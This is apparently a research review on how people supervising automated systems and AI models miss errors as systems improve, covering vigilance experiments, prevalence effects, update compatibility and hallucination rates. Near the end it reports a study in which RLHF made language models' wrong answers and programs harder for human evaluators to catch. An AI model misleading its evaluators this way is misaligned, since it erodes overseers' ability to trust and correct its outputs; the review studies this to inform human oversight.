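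In the recent experiment reported in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 people took repeated drives in a reliable, partly automated car, which failed for the first time at the end of the last drive. Nineteen intervened only after passing a speed limit sign, when they were already over the new limit, and two hit an obstacle. Because the car failed only on the last drive, the experiment can't show whether the same drivers would have reacted sooner on the first.

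### An experiment that found no complacency

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, found that, contrary to their expectation, people did not rely too heavily on a computer aid. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, looking for pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half had an aid that announced these pairs. It missed two of the 24 pairs, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

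The aid missed two pairs for each of the 20 students who used it, one early and one in the last half hour. Those students detected 35 of the 40 missed pairs (87.5%), and the 20 students without the aid detected 36 of the same 40 (90%). Everyone in both groups caught the early pair. Fifteen students with the aid caught the late one, compared with 16 without it. Twenty people per group are too few to rule out a drop of 20 or even 30 percentage points by the end of the session.

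The aid did slow people down at first. Students who had it took 28 seconds on average to find the first missed pair, twice as long as those without it, but by the end the two groups were about equally fast. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted the opposite. The students with the aid may have caught up because they had all seen it fail once by then.

The instructions may explain more. Thackray and Touchstone told students that catching the aid's failures was an important part of their task, and gave them no competing task. Parasuraman and colleagues told people to concentrate on something else. When an organisation adds reviewing AI output to someone's full-time job, the conditions are closer to those of the second experiment.

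### Checking a machine's diagnoses

In most AI supervision, a person receives an answer and decides whether to accept it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task closer to this than watching gauges. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and the student could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers could record which readings each student checked.

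In the second of two experiments, 88 students used an aid that gave a wrong diagnosis after either five or 20 correct ones in a row. Half the students had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| Had seen an earlier wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
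| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, about 20% of the students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with under 5% of those who had. The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, and among students who had never seen the aid fail, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after the longer run. This does not fit well with the idea that attention declines steadily as correct answers accumulate. But 20 correct answers in about two hours is a short record compared with what a developer sees from a coding agent in a month.

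The early failure made students check more for the rest of the session. Those who had seen it checked 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their stated trust, however, slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, trust began to recover within ten seconds of a second failure. People's stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how they check it.

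This experiment provides better evidence for lasting first impressions than the 1993 experiments do, because the researchers varied the first encounter. It also suggests that people who learned on a weak system might stay careful for some time after an upgrade, but only if they had noticed the weak system's errors. The students kept the same aid throughout, so the experiment did not test an upgrade.

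In the first experiment, 56 students developed a supervision habit. Over time, they looked less at readings that were useful but not essential, while still checking more than 90% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues consider this a sensible way to save effort, and it was for the faults in the experiment. But the same habit could be a liability if a new system failed in ways that only the neglected readings revealed, a possibility the experiment did not test.

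Checking the right readings did not always help. Of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. In the second experiment, five of the 11 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had done the same. The researchers stopped the simulation in that experiment and asked students what they had just seen. Four of those five could not report it correctly, including three who said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower.

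People can look at information without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". Bainbridge had noted something similar about operators who copy down numbers without absorbing them. In signal detection theory, this lowers d′, because the evidence is on the screen but does little to inform the decision. It is also hard to detect from outside, because a reviewer who does this would still appear careful in a record of which files they opened.

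### Missing what is rare

In a separate line of research, people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. They tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner brought it to wide attention in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in their artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. In other tasks, miss rates have risen from about 10% to between 30% and 40% or more when experimenters made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

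In these tasks, as in reviewing AI output such as a code change, people can look for as long as they like. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance experiments used signals that soon disappeared, whereas a screener's image stays in view until the screener moves on. People miss rare targets even when they could take longer to look. Training does not remove the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that both radiologists and airport screeners show it.

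As with AI errors, the miss rate can rise while the number of missed targets falls, if targets become rarer. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 40% while the share of bags with a weapon falls from 50% to 1%, the number of missed weapons per 100 bags falls from five to 0.4.

The mechanism is close to what signal detection theory predicts. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's threshold for reporting a target was about 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from other things, d′, did not reliably change. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons lacked usable data.

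A higher threshold may not be the whole explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls more than 1,400 times. The T appeared in either 10% or 50% of the searches. After one in four searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. Once the statistical models accounted for mind wandering, the target's frequency often did little to improve predictions of misses.

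Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect of rarity, partly because the models that left out a direct effect of rarity usually did only slightly better than those that included one. The errors also differ from those in the usual prevalence effect, which brings more misses and fewer false alarms. People whose minds wandered missed more targets but also reported more targets that weren't there, which looks like a loss of d′. It is also unclear whether reliable automation makes people's minds wander. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found no link between the two, contrary to its hypothesis, although it tested only 16 people.

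The two explanations imply different remedies. Telling supervisors that errors are more common or more serious than they think might help those who have raised their threshold for reporting one, but those whose attention has drifted need a break or a shorter queue.

### Seeing problems in more and more places

Under some conditions, people do the reverse. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots, one at a time, that ranged from purple to blue, and asked which were blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. The researchers called this widening of a category as clear examples of it disappear "prevalence-induced concept change".

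A supervisor who behaved like this would become stricter as a model improved. Once crashes and calls to nonexistent functions became rare, they might start to treat an awkward variable name as a defect. They would catch more borderline errors but also reject more correct work.

Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that which effect appears depends on feedback. As targets became rare, people who were told after each judgement whether they had been right raised their threshold, while people without feedback lowered it. Caruso and colleagues' explanation is that feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. People without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no", and may begin to doubt whether they know what a target looks like.

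The reversal is less dependable in visual search than in sorting tasks. When researchers withheld feedback from people looking for road hazards or cancerous blood cells, the usual rise in the threshold disappeared, but people did not reliably become stricter. Across the experiments Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every trial made the rise in the threshold about one standard deviation larger. They warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the prevalence effect in workplaces where feedback is scarce.

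People who supervise AI sometimes get feedback on their checking and sometimes don't. A developer whose tests run within seconds gets rapid and mostly reassuring feedback, which are conditions in which the threshold for flagging an error can rise. A person who checks AI-written summaries may never learn which ones were wrong. The research on feedback suggests that this person would relax less than the developer, or might even become fussier. Tests that miss a defect could be worse than no feedback, because the developer would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to find.

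### Whether complacency explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that complacency is a folk label rather than a scientific explanation. If an investigator says that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the investigator has renamed the miss without explaining it. Such an account can't be proved wrong and can easily be applied to almost any accident. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that related concepts, such as trust in automation, rest on a large body of experiments and make predictions that could turn out false.

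The experiments partly support the reply. Thackray and Touchstone predicted complacency and did not find it, so the prediction can be proved wrong. Researchers can also define complacency by more than the miss. Under a common definition described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a person is complacent only if they monitor the system less often than some reasonable standard and perform worse as a result.

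Choosing that standard is the difficult part, because it can be rational to watch a good machine less. Participants in the 1992 experiment were also following instructions when they attended to the joystick and the fuel. But people with alternating automation caught far more faults, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that they controlled the aircraft and its fuel just as well. The people with constant automation could apparently have monitored better without doing measurably worse at their other tasks.

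Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is much stronger outside the laboratory. Someone investigating a bug that a reviewer missed usually has no comparison group and no record of where the reviewer looked, so they can't tell whether the reviewer skimmed the change, checked for the wrong signs, or read it carefully and was fooled. Calling all of these complacency obscures whether the reviewer was paying less attention or relying on outdated cues.

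### From a reliable machine to a better one

These experiments mostly compare one level of reliability with another, or the start of a session with its end. None moves people permanently from a weak system to a strong one. The alternating automation's reliability rose from 56% to 88% at times, but fell back ten minutes later.

For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the automation off, and participants had to catch every fault themselves. People who had worked with constant automation improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others. This suggests that monitoring habits can persist after a system changes. But because the experiment removed the automation rather than improving it, it provides little evidence about what happens when a system gets better.

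The studies provide even less evidence about stale cues, because the errors looked much the same throughout. A drifting pointer looked the same whether the automation caught 56% or 88% of faults, and a T looked the same however rarely it appeared. To test for stale cues, researchers would have to change what failures look like while keeping their frequency the same.

Another difficulty is that laboratory experiments are short. Manzey and colleagues point out that the effects of experience usually develop over months and years in real workplaces, while their experiments had to produce them within hours. Their participants were also students who had never used the system before. A developer, by contrast, may have spent two years learning how one family of models behaves, with a professional reputation at stake, and may have been embarrassed by the models' mistakes more than once.

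## Experiments in which the system changes during use

A few experiments replace a machine with a better one while people are using it. The paper on the best-known one opens with an example from a hospital. A doctor uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon return to hospital after discharge, so she can offer them a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she may act on the wrong predictions.

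*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to explain how a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions, then tests the idea in a game where the AI improves halfway through.

### Old errors, new errors

Bansal and colleagues use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. Users form a picture of this boundary from experience and use it to decide when to trust the system. An update is locally compatible with a user's picture if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old version was right. It may still make new errors in cases that the user checks anyway. An update is globally compatible if it makes no new errors anywhere, so it is safe for every user, whatever they have learned.

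The table uses invented numbers for the hospital example. The doctor accepts every prediction about elderly patients, checks all the others, and catches 80% of the errors in the predictions they check.

| Patients | Number | Errors, old version | Errors, new version | Escaped errors, old version | Escaped errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly (not checked) | 200 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
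| Others (checked) | 800 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The new version makes 60% fewer errors, but the doctor misses twice as many. She is as diligent as before, but she now spends her time checking 800 predictions that contain no errors. This is a pure case of stale cues, because she still uses the patient's age to decide which predictions to check, and the errors are now elsewhere.

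The result depends on how many of the new errors occur where she isn't looking. If the 20 errors were spread evenly across all patients, she would miss about seven, fewer than before. The update becomes harmful when at least eight of the 20 are among the elderly.

To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, where h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one:

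C(h₁, h₂) = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In the table, the old version is right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, so the score is 930/950, or 0.98. This is the lowest score possible for two systems with these accuracies, because all of the new version's errors are new, yet it looks reassuring for an update that doubled the number of escaped errors. Bansal and colleagues write that the score would be 0 if all the errors were new, but by their formula it is 0 only if the new version fails every case the old one got right. For very accurate systems the score is always close to 1, so a supervisor would learn more from the share of the new version's errors that are new, which here is 100%.

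The score is also an average over all cases, so it can rise while accuracy falls on the cases a particular user handles. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises the system's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on faces. If the doctor notices, they may start to distrust the system and lose the benefit of its advice; otherwise, they go on trusting predictions that have become worse.

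### A game with an update in the middle

Bansal and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to inspect boxes on a virtual assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so the only thing workers could learn was to predict Marvin's mistakes, which depended on visible features such as colour and shape. Marvin might, for example, be wrong about every blue square. In each round the worker either accepted Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or used a tool that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

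Marvin began at 80% accuracy. With these payoffs, a worker who accepted every answer would break even on average, and one who knew exactly when to distrust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents a round.

The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, the error boundary stayed the same. For another, it changed compatibly, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so that Marvin made no new errors. For the last group, Marvin began to fail on boxes it had previously got right. Compatible updates improved performance, but workers in the last group did worse than if Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn the boundary again.

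This is the strongest experimental evidence that stale cues do harm, because the update changed where the errors occurred, which never happened in the monitoring experiments. Marvin was equally accurate in all three groups after the update, so its accuracy can't explain why one group did worse.

The payoffs explain much of the damage. After a compatible update, a worker who kept the old rule would still earn 3.2 cents a round and would only use the tool more than necessary. If all of Marvin's errors moved to boxes that the worker trusted, the same rule would earn 0.2 cents a round. Even a worker who knew the new boundary perfectly would gain only 15 cents from the improvement over the remaining 75 rounds, less than the cost of accepting one wrong answer.

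A larger jump in accuracy could easily have reversed the result. If Marvin had reached 96%, a worker who accepted everything would have earned 3.2 cents a round, as much as someone who understood the old Marvin perfectly. So users can lose more from being less familiar with a system than they gain from a small improvement in it, but this isn't necessarily true of an upgrade that removes most of the system's errors.

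In another respect, the game was easier than real work because workers saw the consequences of each decision immediately and could start learning the new boundary. A developer who accepts a defect that causes no visible error gets no such feedback.

### How many errors an update adds

Bansal and colleagues chose Marvin's new errors themselves, so they also checked whether ordinary retraining produces such errors. They trained simple prediction models on 200 examples, trained them again on 5,000, and compared the two versions. The table gives the compatibility scores, averaged over 500 runs.

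| Prediction | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The lowest score, 0.40, means that the retrained model got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. Both versions predicted the same thing, and the new one did better on the measure Bansal and colleagues used, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.68.

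That measure is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. It does not measure the share of predictions that are right. With a compatibility score of 0.40, the new model can be right more often than the old one only if the old one was right less than about 63% of the time. Some of the new errors may therefore come from a change in the cutoff between yes and no predictions, and it is unclear how much of the change between models a doctor would experience as an improvement.

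Updates to language models also add errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and counts "negative flips", answers that were right before the update and wrong after it. The number of negative flips divided by the number of answers the old model got right equals 1 minus the compatibility score.

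Sheng and Lu tested five model updates on problems from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems. The older models solved between 43 and 125 of the problems used, and each newer model failed between 10 and 17 of those its predecessor had solved. That was at least 8% of the older model's successes in every update, and no compatibility score was above 0.92.

One of these flips occurred on a problem that describes n cars driving in each direction and asks for the number of collisions. Qwen2.5 correctly returned n × n. Qwen3 returned n(n − 1)/2, the number of possible pairs among n cars. The code runs and the formula looks plausible for a counting problem, so a developer who had seen the older model handle such tasks would have little reason to check it.

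Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers would flip from measures such as the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's. No measure worked best for every kind of task or every update, even though they had access to the internals of both models. Predicting flips would presumably be harder for a user who sees only the answers. But these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so the rates may not hold for the much stronger models that developers now use as agents.

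### Trust after a weak start

Another group of experiments suggests that people who start with a bad system may trust its improved version too little, although the usual worry about old habits is that people will trust the new system too much.

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether a pattern of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was 51 to 49 and the pattern appeared for only 1.2 seconds, so people had good reason to use the automated recommendation that came with it. Over 300 trials, the reliability of the recommendations rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points for 53 people, and fell from 100% to 50% for another 45. Participants were not told whether their own answers or the recommendations were right.

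People whose aid was improving came to trust it less, and their trust had not recovered by the last 50 trials, when the aid was always right. In another experiment, 49 people used an aid whose reliability started at 70% and reached 100% by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to rebuild when people start with a very unreliable system.

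An aid that is right half the time on a choice between two colours is no better than a coin toss. Early coding assistants made plenty of mistakes but were much more useful than that, so the group whose aid started at 70% accuracy may be the closer comparison. However, Rittenberg and colleagues recruited that group separately instead of assigning people at random to a starting accuracy.

People's behavior also differed from what they said. Those who started at 50% became more accurate as the aid improved, which suggests that they were using it more while claiming to trust it less. Those who started at 70% trusted the aid more as it improved, but their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%. In the last three blocks, they could have scored 100% by copying the aid every time. Without feedback they could not have known this, but their results show that too much suspicion also causes errors.

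Two follow-ups, with 80 people each, used the same range of reliability. In one, reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people answered first, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. Trust stayed flat whether the aid was improving or getting worse, and did not differ between the two groups. But people with the improving aid tended to switch to its answer more often over time, and people with the worsening aid less often. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, though neither trend was by itself.

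In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) gave people the right answer after every trial, which should have made it easy to notice that the aid was changing. Yet people who had started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after it became no more accurate than a coin toss. This fits the idea of premature cognitive commitment, because people held to their first impression despite repeated chances to revise it.

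The people who started with the reliable aid also did worse when it deteriorated. Their accuracy tracked the aid's more closely, probably because they relied on it more. On this evidence, a new user who has only worked with a strong model may be at greater risk when it fails than an experienced user who has also worked with a weak one.

Lasting distrust is therefore a real possibility, but the experiments did not consistently find it. When the aid started at 50%, people's trust fell in the original experiment and was lower than the other group's in the 2025 follow-up, but the low start made no difference in the 2024 follow-up. In all three experiments, people became more accurate as their aid improved.

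Students' stated trust in the life-support aid was a poor guide to how closely they checked it, and stated trust may also be a poor guide to how many failures people catch. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) had people use an aid whose reliability either rose from 80% to 95% or fell from 95% to 80%, in steps of five percentage points. How closely people's trust matched the aid's reliability had little to do with how well they performed or how many of its failures they detected. Merritt and colleagues did not report results for the two directions separately, so their experiment doesn't show whether starting with a less reliable aid made people warier.

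### How people revise their estimates

If people learned slowly enough, an old system's record would distort their view of the new one for months. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) measured this learning in students who classified ships with an automated aid. After each decision, the students found out whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment it was 60% for some students and 90% for others over the first 40 decisions, then 75% for everyone. On average, estimates moved towards the true figure with a lag and never fully reached it.

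Researchers have since fitted seven learning rules, and a baseline with no learning, to the estimates of 240 of these students. One of the simplest is the delta rule, in which a person moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a developer with a learning rate of 0.1 thinks a system is right 60% of the time. One correct output raises the estimate to 0.6 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.6), or 64%. After ten correct outputs in a row it is 86%, and after 20 it is 95%. One failure then lowers it to 86%, and it takes about ten more successes to return to 95%.

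Someone who gave every past outcome equal weight would change their estimate much more slowly. If they had seen 100 outputs from the old system, 60 of them correct, then 20 correct outputs from the new one would raise their estimate of the system's accuracy from 60% to only 67%. Very few students behaved like this.

A variant of the delta rule with two running estimates, one slow and one fast, fitted best in seven of the eight experimental conditions. People use the slow estimate until the two differ by more than some threshold, then switch to the fast one. With learning rates of 0.05 and 0.3 and a threshold of 20 percentage points, a developer who starts at 60% would report 64% after two correct outputs and 86% after the third. This developer would adapt quickly to a real upgrade but also overreact to luck, since a system that is right 60% of the time will produce three correct outputs in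 a row more than a fifth of the time.

These results make it unlikely that most people keep assuming an old system's error rate for long, provided they find out whether each output was right. The exceptions could still matter, because the baseline with no learning best described between 7% and 47% of the students whose data clearly favoured one rule, depending on the condition.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), an experiment with 75 people, found that failures changed trust more than successes did. In the delta rule, this would mean a higher learning rate for failures. If that rate were 0.3, one mistake would lower the developer's estimate from 95% to 67%. Frequent, visible failures would keep a weak model's users wary, but users of a strong model with silent defects would rarely see the failures that change trust most.

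People are also poor at telling whether a system has changed. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 people watched a virtual robot sort objects into two bins and said whether its reliability had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. They typically decided after five to seven observations. They were right 67% of the time when reliability had changed by 50 percentage points, and 48% of the time when it had changed by 25 points. When nothing had changed, they were right only 36% of the time and otherwise reported a change.

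A developer usually knows when a new model has arrived, which makes the task easier, but may not know how much better it is. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a system that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 98% of the time takes nearly 600 outcomes from each. Release notes and other people's opinions probably shape a user's expectations long before their own experience could.

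The ship and robot tasks are far from everyday AI use. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI answers for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 7,200 answers, people learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases the rating did not change. It was more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person had expected, and the changes were about as large as they would be under a standard statistical rule.

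That looks more like occasional large revisions than steady learning, although Biswas and colleagues caution that people may have changed their minds slightly without adjusting the number. If the pattern is real, a supervisor who already expects a system to be good would mostly keep that opinion while the system performs well and revise it after a surprise.

### Too suspicious and still looking in the wrong place

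Distrust left over from a weak system is nearly the opposite of relaxed attention, but it doesn't correct stale cues about where the system makes mistakes. The doctor in the hospital example was too suspicious of the system's predictions for younger patients and not suspicious enough of those for elderly ones. If a bad experience had made her wary of the system in general, she might have checked all 1,000 predictions. With the same 80% detection rate, she would have missed four errors instead of 20. If the experience had made her wary only of the kinds of predictions that used to be wrong, she would still have missed 20.

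Whether the habits developers formed on early coding assistants still work on better models may depend on what they concluded from the errors. If they concluded that AI code needs careful reading, their habit should survive an upgrade, though it will waste some effort. Developers who learned to look for invented function names may spend the time they need for reading the code on that check instead. Nobody has tested which lesson people learn, because none of these experiments combined a large improvement in accuracy with errors that users could learn to predict. The assembly-line game moved the errors to new places but improved accuracy by only five percentage points. The colour experiments improved accuracy by up to 50 points, but the aid's errors followed no pattern that a user could learn.

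No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed people from one language model to a stronger one and recorded which errors they missed. Sheng and Lu compared successive models without users, and Biswas and colleagues studied users of a single system. *MUSCLE* (2024), which proposes a way to make updated language models behave more like their predecessors, argues that users may have developed ways of coping with a model's mistakes. When both the old and new models are wrong, it counts repeating the old mistake as better for the user than making a different one. This is plausible, but the paper assumes it without measuring how users respond.

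The game may exaggerate how much useful knowledge language model users could lose in an upgrade. Marvin's failures depended on two or three visible features, and a worker could learn them within 75 rounds. A language model's failures rarely follow such a simple rule. Many users probably have only a rough idea of where their current model goes wrong. If so, they have less knowledge for an upgrade to make obsolete, but they were also missing more errors before it.

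## Studies of people checking AI answers and advice

Someone reading a chatbot's answer can judge it by little more than its content, its wording and their own knowledge of the subject. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) repeats the familiar worry that better models' errors are harder to catch.

That could become true if models started giving wrong answers where they used to reply "I don't know," which users noticed as a failure. It could also become true if the wrong answers became more persuasive. Researchers have measured both changes, and neither seems to follow from greater ability alone.

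### From no answer to a wrong answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve from BLOOM, an open project by the research collaboration BigScience. The models had to add numbers, solve anagrams, name cities, answer science questions and do practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers worded each task in 15 ways and classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

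The larger models that developers had tuned to follow instructions gave more correct answers than the early models, but also more incorrect ones, because they rarely avoided a question. GPT-4 almost never did. In pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models that differed only in this tuning, the tuned versions avoided far fewer questions and got far more wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that such tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain.

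Users can see when a model avoids a question, but they have to check a plausible answer to find out that it is wrong. Suppose an old model gets 40 questions in 100 right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 65 right, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. A user who catches half the wrong answers from each would miss 10 from the old model and 15 from the new one. The user misses more errors even though the new model gets more questions right and the user checks just as well. This is an exception to the assumption that stronger systems err less often, at least if avoided questions don't count as errors.

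Much of the early models' avoidance consisted of text that happened not to answer the question, rather than a sign that they had recognised it as too hard. When the tuned models avoided a question, they were more likely to say that they didn't know. Zhou and colleagues welcome this change but found it too inconsistent to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and none used external tools or the longer reasoning of later systems. Zhou and colleagues have since collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe the examples as anecdotal, so the examples show that the problems persisted but not how common they were.

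### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, has more recent figures. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The scoring penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

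Zhou and colleagues used nearly the same ratio, wrong answers as a share of wrong and avoidant ones, and found that it rose as models grew. Ability alone does not explain this, because the strongest models of 2026 do not all have high rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that two Google models have the lowest rates on the current questions, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

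Carbon led Artificial Analysis' overall ranking in late October, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and Astra narrowly overtook it three weeks later. But when Astra doesn't answer a question correctly, it is about five times as likely as Carbon to have given a wrong answer.

A model that knows more facts may still guess when it doesn't know an answer. When Artificial Analysis compared models before Astra's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22 questions in 100 wrongly. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so Fable 5.1 gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon despite its higher accuracy.

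The trend over time is also mixed. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, all but three of the models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on an earlier set of the test's questions, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement to fewer hallucinations. Developers apparently have a good deal of control over how often their models guess.

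Differences between models are a separate problem for supervisors. Someone who had worked with Argon could reasonably learn that a straight answer is usually right, because Argon nearly always holds back when it lacks the answer. If they moved to GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger model overall, that sign would become a stale cue and mislead them, even if they read every answer as closely as before. Someone who moved from Astra to Argon would waste time checking answers that needed it less.

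The test involves no human reviewers, so it can't show whether anyone would believe the wrong answers. It also measures what models can recall, so a user whose chatbot searches the web before answering may see quite different errors.

### Whether people notice the wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts recruited online, to judge models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. People accepted wrong answers rarely enough for the researchers to call this safe only on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. Both are simple to verify, since a reader can redo a short sum or compare the letters of two words. No level of difficulty was safe for questions about cities, science questions or text-processing tasks.

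Participants did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, although they could tell which questions were hard and the models made more mistakes on them. Under signal detection theory, they should have lowered their threshold for suspicion where errors were more common. Part of the reason they didn't may be that a non-expert has no good way to check a graduate-level chemistry answer.

People accepted wrong answers without first seeing a long run of correct ones, so this result has little to do with relaxed attention. It is also only indirect evidence about stale cues, because Zhou and colleagues report the judgements by difficulty and not by model. We therefore can't tell whether the same person would find GPT-4's errors harder to catch than GPT-3's.

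*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of two versions of the same model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A second model that imitates human ratings usually does most of the scoring.

The researchers used two small open models. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice.

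RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their errors much harder to catch. The table gives the share of all judgements that were mistaken and the detection rate, which covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task | Mistaken judgements, before RLHF | After | Detection rate, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings specific to the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
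| Reading questions, general ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The evaluators chose between two answers to each reading question, and in the worst case their accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

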